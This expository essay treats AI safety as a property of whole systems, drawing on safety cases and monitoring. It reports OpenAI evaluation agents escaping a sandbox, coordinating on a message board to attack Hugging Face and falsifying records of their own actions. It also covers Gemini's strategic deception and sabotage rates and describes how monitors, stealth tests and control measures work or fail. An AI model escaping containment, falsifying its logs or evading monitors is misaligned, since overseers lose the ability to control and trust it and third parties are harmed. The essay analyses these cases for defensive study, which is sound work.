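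METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation. They already knew how to produce the secret strings by cheating, but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

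Agents are harder to contain when they can communicate. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a way out. If they are isolated, about six will escape. If they can share what they find, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one finds a way out, and then all 1,200 can use it.

METR also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, some part of the record was false, though always on a small scale. Any safeguard in which a person or program reads the record of what an agent did depends on that record being accurate.

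METR's account is the best independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but it has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The investigation did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

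Nobody noticed the escape in time to stop it. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had programs that monitored models' written reasoning, but didn't run them on these evaluations. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

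One team at OpenAI had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the installation service, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the routes to the internet that it knew about. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board. By July 8, agents had found new routes and set up another message board.

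The incident refutes the claim that the sandbox would contain every policy, since one escape is enough to disprove it. It doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues' theorem, because OpenAI never had anything like a perfect filter.

It also shows how much the policy still mattered. Some agents read the message board and declined to join the attack because they judged it unethical. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. The harness and system prompt are part of the environment, but they work by changing what the model tries to do.

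### Layers of safeguards

OpenAI responded partly by making its barriers less dependent on one another. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described removing potentially vulnerable shared services and designing its network so that one compromised part would not open a path to the internet. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

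In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out four kinds of safeguard: alignment of the model, sandboxing, mechanisms that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If one fails, another is meant to prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone who can. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises how the emphasis changes as a model moves towards release.

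| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated training and testing | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' real work, with access to the internet and OpenAI's source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' work | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during the research stage, and it accepts that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. It now trains these models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't claim the sandboxes are impossible to breach.

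OpenAI has to loosen a model's isolation once employees start using it for real work, because the work requires access to systems that a sandbox would block. OpenAI then relies much more on how the model tends to behave, which is a property of the policy. Claims about the environment are therefore strongest when the model is doing the least for people outside the laboratory.

Monitoring also depends on the policy. OpenAI tests how easy each model is to monitor, because a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. If further training taught a model to leave such intentions out of its reasoning, the same monitor would become less effective.

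A lapse on September 20 shows how the new layers work in practice. An agent doing a training task involving search used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot, 日本時事新聞 reports. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

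The safeguards failed on September 20 if the failure set is "a model reaches the internet", but they worked if it is "a model damages someone else's systems", because people stopped the agent before it did anything serious. Monitoring can support only the second kind of claim, and it needs time to work, just as the robot needs room to brake. At speed 3 the robot needs three steps to stop, or six if its brakes respond one turn late.

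OpenAI has shortened part of that delay. Its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and output from frontier research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. The stop doesn't depend on how individual researchers wrote their programs. In September, however, nearly all of the delay came before anyone gave the instruction. OpenAI's system now pauses the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes the wait for a human decision, but detecting the problem still takes time.

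## Safe parts in an unsafe whole

OpenAI designed its safeguards to back one another up, but the parts of a system can also combine to cause harm that none of them would cause alone. System safety engineers treat this as the central problem of their field. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known advocate of the view that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

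Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They call safety an emergent property, meaning that it is simple to describe for the whole system but needlessly complicated to describe in terms of its components. A traffic jam is also emergent, since it is easy to describe for a stretch of road but awkward to describe one car at a time.

This definition is mild because it allows the whole to be predicted from its parts. Somebody who knew the position of every car and the habits of every driver could in principle predict the jam, and the risk R(π, E) likewise follows from the policy and its environment. It is a mistake, though, to assess each part separately and assume that the whole must be safe if the parts are. Kroll and colleagues think people often make this mistake with AI, by treating a model's scores on safety or alignment tests as if they showed that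 the system using it is safe.

### A hazard analysis of one small system

Suppose a coding agent must ask a human reviewer before it deletes anything. The company keeps no backups. At 10:00 the agent asks to delete a folder of old test results, and the reviewer checks that nobody uses the folder and approves. At 10:30 a colleague saves a week's work there. The agent finishes another step and deletes the folder at 11:00.

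The agent asked first and deleted only the folder it had permission to delete. The reviewer's decision was right at the time, and the colleague was free to use the folder. The agent and the reviewer could both have had perfect test results.

Leveson's method of hazard analysis, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for accidents of this kind before they happen. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses and hazards. The loss here is work that the company needs. The hazard is that the agent deletes a file that somebody needs and that exists nowhere else.
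2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback they get. The reviewer approves or refuses the agent's requests, and the agent sends commands to the file store. The reviewer's only feedback is a list of what the folder contained when the agent asked. Colleagues also change the files, but nothing tells the reviewer about it.
3. Go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe.
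4. For each unsafe command, work out what could lead to it.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the reviewer's approval, they are:

| Kind of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The reviewer ignores a request, the disk fills up, and colleagues can't save their work |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The reviewer approves the deletion of a folder that is in use |
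| Too early, too late or out of order | The approval takes effect after the folder has changed |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The approval stays valid, and the agent uses it again on next week's files |

A test of the reviewer's judgement would cover the second row, but the accident is in the third. The fourth step is to find out why an approval could be out of date, and the drawing shows that the reviewer gets no updates about the folder. A more careful reviewer wouldn't have helped. The company could have the software cancel an approval when the folder changes, or train the agent to check again just before deleting. The second remedy changes only the agent, so even when an accident comes from an interaction, the best repair may be to change a single part.

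STPA lists scenarios but doesn't estimate how likely they are. The list also depends on what analysts include in their diagram of the system. If they forgot that colleagues use the file store, they would probably have missed this accident.

### A safety record from another aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when people rely on a part's record in a different system. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. Both times, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had already used a system of the same name on the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker derived from its 767 airliner.

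Kroll and colleagues say Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance on the tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. The published documents support a slightly narrower claim, that Boeing used the tanker as a reason for less scrutiny. *After Lion Air crash, Boeing doubled down on faulty 737 MAX assumptions* (Gates, 2019) describes a Boeing presentation on how the company developed and certified MCAS. Boeing's position was that MCAS was not "new/novel" on the MAX because a similar system was already on the tanker. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has to be closely involved in testing and certifying features that are new.

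*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, compares the two versions.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors of the wing's angle to the air | At least two | One at a time |
| Movements of the stabilizer | Once per activation | Repeated |
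| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the stick | Carry out a procedure for a runaway stabilizer |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reached a similar conclusion in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that MCAS should have been treated as novel because its function and implementation differed in important ways from the tanker's. The tanker differed on the first three safety issues in the FAA's summary of its review: the single sensor, the repeated commands and the software's authority over the stabilizer.

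Safety evidence for one version of the 737 MAX's design did not carry over to the next. Its flight-control software, MCAS, originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to include the low-speed extension.

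Boeing had also assumed that the pilots, who are part of the whole too, would respond to a faulty activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would have moved only a little over 1 degree by then, which Boeing thought pilots could easily correct. But in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The panel found no studies to support the official guidance on reaction times, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer.

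These crashes show why a safety record may not transfer. The tanker's good record was evidence about MCAS with two sensors, limited power and an easy override. People can't tell from the record alone which of those conditions produced it, and they may not find out until they remove one. The crashes are not a pure case of an accident without a broken part, because a sensor gave false readings on both flights, and the House committee found that the resulting dives violated Boeing's own requirements for MCAS.

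### Grouping the same agents differently

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave early evidence of a similar problem in AI. It showed that people could misuse some combinations of models far more often than any of the models alone, even though each was safe by itself. The models tested are now long out of date. Later studies look at what happens when agents work together without anyone intending harm.

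An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) separates the effect of grouping from the behaviour of individual agents. Each agent in a group of nine could request resource A, request resource B or wait. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents requested A and at least two requested B. The agents in a group all saw the same random number in their prompts in one condition, and each saw a different number in the other. The researchers used the same prompts in both conditions and changed only which agents they grouped together.

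The individual choices hardly changed, so a tester who counted only those would have seen almost no difference between the conditions. For one model, 160 of 216 agents requested A when their group shared a number, and 158 did when the numbers differed. But in that second case, the mix of choices within groups let nine of the 24 groups finish all their jobs.

### Why a team misses what one agent would catch

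*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety. It compares a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000.

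No program could catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients and also keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient. Catching 27 costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. A program that stays within $1,000 can treat only 14 people, so it misses at least half of the cases. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

The team's project manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6 and 5 or less for the other two models.

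More capable models don't always make worse teams. In a second task, agents built a program that recommended news articles, with the goals of avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse than a single agent. A developer who knew how each model behaved alone, and even in one kind of team, couldn't have predicted the result in the other.

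Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group each leave a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they noticed. Across the five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points.

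That analysis is suggestive but not conclusive. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether the agents had tested, noticed the problem and tried to fix it. It had to support every judgement with a quotation, but it had been given each run's final result beforehand, which could still have biased the evidence it selected. The three behaviours explained the gap less well for the news program, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

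The researchers tried several remedies. A group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any module. The lead restored the testing and fixing that the teams had neglected, and the document seems to have made each coder more cautious.

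A team that catches fewer sepsis cases also spends less, so a lower safety score isn't misconduct in itself. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard because it shows how the model balances the two goals when given the whole task. All five models are versions of Claude, so the same remedies may not work for other models.

The weights were the same in both arrangements, which supports the view that safety depends on the whole system. But the result also depended on the model's disposition to stay within its assigned task. Developers usually want this disposition, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents can also cause harm by going beyond their assignment. A model trained to intervene more readily might be safer on this team but more dangerous elsewhere.

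### One agent each, or one for everyone

Unlike agents in a team, which share a goal, the agents that Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied in *Worse Together* work for different people and compete for something they share. They created 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a group in which each person had their own agent. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, in groups whose agents could send messages.

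| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for software changes | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, where facts about a patient arrive over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.2% | 84.6% |
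| Clinic, where all the facts arrive in one call | The same | 71.1% | 83.3% |

The fourth setting involved group orders and bookings in which one person had made a particular request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. Some requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

Some failures clearly came from the interaction between agents. With separate agents, somebody had sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had the message in view when it placed the order in only 47–67%. It was much more likely to honour a request it had seen. The researchers then reran failed episodes with a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% without the rule.

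However, more communication doesn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message one another succeeded less often than agents that couldn't (69.5% against 81.0%), possibly because both could already share information through patient notes. Agents were also more likely to do nothing in larger groups. In the computing setting, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen.

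Most of these outcomes measure how well a group did rather than how safe it was, though a missed deadline for an urgent patient is a safety matter. The study also doesn't show that separate agents must do worse. With stricter instructions about booking and following up, Opus 5 agents in the clinic succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. Someone in the clinic has the authority to write those instructions for everyone, but Paliskara and colleagues note that nobody may have that authority where different people's agents meet.

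### Can anyone certify a part?

Manufacturers sell certified parts every day, often with very good results, which seems hard to explain if safety belongs only to the whole. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in aviation's safety record, which at the time was one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The panel also found that the rule for approving changes to an existing aircraft dealt effectively with separate changes but was weaker at addressing how they added up, fitted together and affected the crew.

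Certifying a part works when the certificate lists the part's assumptions, as in assume-guarantee reasoning, and somebody checks that they hold in the finished product. Engineers also have methods for certifying a part before they know where it will be used. Evidence about parts can therefore help establish safety, contrary to the strong version of the system view. Kroll and colleagues don't hold that version, since they call checks on components necessary but insufficient. Even "necessary" may be too strong, because a company with good backups can tolerate an agent that often deletes the wrong file.

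Certifying parts is harder when they can interact in many ways. A system of ten parts has 45 pairs and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, which is too many to test if each needs thousands of runs. Engineers keep the problem manageable by limiting how parts can affect one another. For example, a sensor may send a computer only one number. Language model agents can send each other any text, and each message may change what the recipient does next. A certificate for one agent would therefore depend on many assumptions about the others, unless the designer restricted what they can exchange. The rule that blocked checkout was a small restriction of this kind.

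### How far the system extends

Kroll and colleagues use "AI system" to include the software around a model, the people who approve and operate it, their incentives, and even cultural practices and political and economic forces. No one could test a safety claim about a system of that size, because nobody can run a society 10,000 times and count the failures. A wide enough system will also always contain a cause of any accident, so blaming the system is never wrong, but it doesn't help anyone prevent the next accident.

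The wide view is more useful when it leads to specific facts that people can check and arrangements they can change. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the regulator's behalf, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people. An investigator can look widely for causes and still define the system more narrowly when stating a risk that somebody has to measure.

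### Risk from the AI itself

Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself. They think these questions distract from how risk arises when components interact in real systems. They are right that a model with no tools and no readers harms nobody. But their own account of accidents gives a reason to worry about one kind of component more than others.

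Suppose one of the 1,013 combinations in a ten-part system is dangerous. A worn valve or a tired operator might not trigger it by chance for years. A capable policy that pursues ends its developers didn't intend may search for it as a way around a restriction. The more a system's safety depends on interactions that nobody has examined, the more a component can gain by examining them. Such a policy is a hazard in almost any system that gives it enough access to do useful work, though the amount of harm still depends on the system.

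The Hugging Face attack had both kinds of cause. Better communication within OpenAI might have stopped the agents sooner, as Kroll and colleagues' account would suggest, but the agents had also sought out flaws and combined them to escape.

An analyst can include a misaligned policy in STPA as another reason a controller might give an unsafe command, but the usual remedies may not work on it. When a controller acts on outdated information, designers give it better feedback, such as a warning that the folder has changed since the reviewer approved its deletion. That helps an agent that is trying to protect people's work, but an agent trying to destroy it would learn from the same warning that the folder now contains something to delete.

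## What published safety cases claim, and about what

A developer who can't rule out that a model is misaligned still has to decide whether to use it. Some developers have begun to publish their reasons for that decision as safety cases. These cases are a good record of whether developers rely in practice on the model, its surroundings or the way they trained it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

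*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the coding agent can't delete the backups". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a record of tests. An argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a company asked its agent 500 times to delete the backups, and it failed every time. That alone is weak evidence that the agent can't delete them, because a better agent might have found a way. The company could also argue that the storage service blocks any deletion without a certain key, and that the agent can't obtain that key. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any step in the argument a defeater. At PocketOS, where an agent found an access token in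 an unrelated file, the defeater would have been that nobody had checked which keys the agent could read.

Conventional safety cases start from a detailed design and a list of known hazards. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers discover a model's abilities after training it, so new tests can change what the case has to cover. If a business builds on someone else's model, the supplier may also update that model without notice.

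### Four arguments for advanced AI

*Safety Cases* (2024) proposes four kinds of argument that a developer could make about an advanced AI system.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What the claim is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried | The policy's capabilities |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model if it tried | The environment |
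| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but won't | The policy's dispositions |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe | The judgement of another AI |

Inability is the easiest of these arguments to test, but it stops holding as models improve. Control arguments hold for longer, until a model can defeat its safeguards. To argue that a model is trustworthy, developers have to predict what it will choose to do, possibly in situations that nobody can stage. Deference relies on an adviser's judgment of whether the new model is safe, so people would have to establish the adviser's reliability some other way. An adviser with the same weights as the new model might share its faults.

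None of the four arguments is about the learning algorithm, although facts about training can serve as evidence. For example, a developer might support an inability argument by showing that it left hazardous biology out of the pretraining data.

Real cases can combine several arguments. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) claims that the model was weak at deception on complex tasks and that it had no consistent dangerous goals, and it also discusses monitoring. Both claims are about the policy, and the first supports the second, because an audit of a model's goals is more convincing if the model is bad at fooling auditors. But Anthropic warned that it was not highly confident in how well it had elicited the abilities behind the first claim. If the tests understated the model's skill at deception, the audit of its goals would also be less convincing.

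### Google DeepMind's inability case

Google DeepMind published the most explicit case of this kind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues ends its developers didn't intend. Its top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do severe harm when used inside the company, even if it were misaligned.

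The argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to work out and use relevant facts about its deployment. For the first branch, DeepMind considered three ways a model inside the company could do damage: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and steering people into bad decisions. It then argued by analogy that, since ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

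The conclusion follows if both branches are true. The second branch has some redundancy, because the model has to lack only one of the two abilities. If there is a 10% chance that DeepMind is wrong about stealth and a 10% chance that it is wrong about situational awareness, the chance that it is wrong about both is only 1%, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, because a model that deliberately did badly in tests, or testers who failed to bring out its abilities, could make both results wrong at once. The redundancy also doesn't protect against an error in the first branch. If there is a 20% chance that a model could do severe harm with only one of these abilities, or neither, that is by far the largest doubt about the case.

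### The tests and their results

DeepMind supported the second branch with 11 tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In Max Tokens, a situational awareness test, the task needs a longer answer than the agent's settings let it write at one time, so the agent can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its settings. In Strategic Rule Breaking, a stealth test, the agent handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking the company's rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises any it finds, so the agent has to learn when it can break the rules without being caught.

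*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, gives results from 50 attempts at each test. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every attempt at eight of the 11 situational awareness tests. Its highest success rate on the other three was 42%, on a test that required it to give itself access to more tools. It had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests. On the other two it did about as well as people, with 44% on a test of sabotaging decisions and 35% on one that involved spotting a pattern in the overseer's checks.

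Google concluded that the model had not reached the level at which Google would worry about losing control. That seems a fair reading of the scores, but a low score is not enough to show that a model is unable to do something. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing all 50 attempts, yet over 1,000 opportunities it would succeed about 50 times. If one success were enough to do severe harm, a model with the 42% success rate could not usefully be called unable to do it.

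### Which model, in which deployment?

In April 2026 six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). Each had spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified the safety case's top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its harness, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They drew a diagram of a realistic deployment with 11 components, including a person who sets the tasks, a person who approves the results, software that assembles the model's prompts, a store of memories and several monitors. In their view, DeepMind's tests covered only one of the 11, the language model.

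That slightly overstates the problem, because Google ran the tests with added software that made the model reason, reflect and plan. But the case doesn't describe the harness that employees would use, and any difference between it and the test software could matter for both abilities. A model that can't work out where it is running may not need to if its prompt already contains internal documents. A harness that carries out long chains of harmless-looking steps can also make a harmful plan hard to spot, even if the model isn't especially good at hiding things.

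"Internal deployment" was just as unclear, since it could have meant use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome, Search and Gmail. The same policy could carry very different risks in those two environments. DeepMind also hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold: losses of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

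These gaps make it hard to say which kind of argument DeepMind was making. It called the case an inability argument, which would make it a claim about the policy. But the first branch depends on how well people oversee the model. The reviewers also understood that DeepMind had worded the top claim broadly because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, which is a control argument. The case is therefore about both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's oversight of it. If employees started approving the model's code without reading it, the top claim could become false without any change to the weights.

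### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers then looked for counter-examples to the first branch, and in particular to a claim that supports it: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". They found two main ones:

- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated losses were $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
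- On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use. It sent more than 4 million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

In both cases, people who weren't hiding anything had access to a system where one change could do enormous damage, and the ordinary checks failed to stop that change. The reviewers infer that a misaligned model with similar access wouldn't need exceptional stealth either.

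CrowdStrike alone refutes the supporting claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. It wouldn't help DeepMind much to reply that it meant deliberate sabotage and that both incidents were accidents, because a reviewer who misses a faulty line of code written by mistake will probably miss the same line written on purpose.

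The reviewers mention a third example only in passing, although it fits better. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on positions that one of its traders had concealed. He acted deliberately and under ordinary oversight. DeepMind could say that he had top human-level stealth, but its safety case doesn't define that term. Without a definition, anyone can defend the premise against any counter-example by calling the culprit exceptionally stealthy.

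The premise would withstand these objections if it covered only sabotage that takes many steps over a long period while people check the work, such as slowly corrupting a research programme. A model would need considerable stealth for that, but much less to do damage with a single change that somebody approves. DeepMind could therefore keep its argument for prolonged sabotage and rely on limited permissions, staged releases and quick reversal for single harmful changes.

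The reviewers also described harms that begin with an employee's mistake. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that mistakenly has powerful credentials and open internet access. The agent finds the credentials, sends some out and establishes itself elsewhere. The reviewers thought this moderately plausible, and listed stealth and situational awareness as helpful to the agent but not necessary. Less than three months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an evaluation that the company's monitors didn't cover, so the agents had little need for stealth.

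### How strong was the evidence?

The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the specific skills DeepMind had tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. In nine of the 11 situational awareness tests, the agent had to realise that it needed to edit a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. Each test took place in a single session, so none could detect awareness that builds up as an agent stores memories over weeks.

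The stealth tests also provided uneven evidence. The best came from two tests in which the model had to cover its tracks and get forbidden content past a monitor. The reviewers thought the two tests on which Gemini matched people counted slightly against DeepMind's claim. They also noted that DeepMind offered no argument to rule out deliberate underperformance. A model that underperformed deliberately would have to recognise the tests, which is one of the abilities DeepMind claims Gemini lacks, so the argument is partly circular.

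The review deserves some caution as well. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, which helps to find flaws but isn't a good way to estimate risk. Some of their complaints are about compliance with Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create. For example, its guidance discourages arguments of the form "A or B". That rule is sensible for a reactor, but breaking it isn't an error of logic. The reviewers also weren't sure whether DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision or had published it as research, but they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. They describe the gaps as typical of the field, and praise DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

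### What DeepMind did next

DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply to the review. Google's other documents show how it has used the argument since.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), published before the review, applied the same reasoning to a new model. An early version of Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11 situational awareness tests and one of four or five stealth tests (the report gives both totals). Google called this approach exploratory and set no formal criteria for accepting risk under it.

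Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts agreed that this could affect users, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. They were relying on the model's limited abilities to offset a fault in its dispositions.

The new tests also updated only the second branch. For the first, Google cited the 2025 paper, although its employees' use of AI and their oversight of it may have changed since then. Rerunning the tests for each model can keep the claim about the policy up to date without updating the claim about the environment.

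Google's revised safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out ten days before the review, so it can't be a reply, but it does plan for the inability argument failing. Once a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out its seriously undermining human control, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. It can accept that risk if safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, have reduced it enough (a control argument), or if the model is very unlikely to have propensities that would lead to significant harm (a trustworthiness argument). Google requires a full safety case only at a higher level, when a model can greatly speed up or automate AI research.

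The second ground would need evidence about what Gemini tends to do. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports tests for sabotage in simulated tasks. Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% when the program running the simulation provoked them more strongly. Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. These aren't rates for ordinary use, and evaluation awareness affected some results, usually by making Gemini act more safely. But the results would make it hard to argue that the models have no tendency to scheme, so Google would probably have to rely more on control.

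### Certifying a part before anyone knows the whole

DeepMind's safety case covers its own use of Gemini. Most organisations that use a frontier model didn't train it, so they need to know whether a developer's safety case can support their own.

Carmakers have the same problem with the parts they buy. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part that isn't designed for one particular vehicle. The supplier uses assume-guarantee reasoning. It assumes a context, derives safety requirements from it, and shows that the part meets them. It gives the carmaker its assumptions along with the part, and the carmaker has to check that they hold in its vehicle. If one doesn't, somebody has to change the part or the vehicle, or produce a new argument.

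McDermid and colleagues use an electric motor to show why this is hard. The danger from a faulty motor depends on what it drives. A car may crash if its power-steering motor stops without warning, but a seat-adjustment motor can stop at any time without hurting anyone. The safest response to a fault can also differ. A window motor should stop, because the window might be closing on a child's fingers, but a motor that cools an overheating battery should not stop.

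The standard's risk classes depend on how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the situation and how easily a driver could keep control. These are all facts about the vehicle and the road, so the motor's supplier has to guess them. If the supplier assumes too much risk, the motor becomes expensive, and if it assumes too little, some customers can't use the motor.

A motor does only a few things, so its maker can probably list most of the jobs people will give it. A general-purpose language model, however, could be writing code for a robot in one office and summarising medical records in the next. Its developer can't analyse every job, so any context they assume will be either narrow or vague.

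### A component safety case for a coding agent

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that AI developers supply component safety cases, which customers could build into their own. They found that developers don't currently do this. To see how it would work, they tried using DeepMind's scheming case as a component of a safety case for an invented company.

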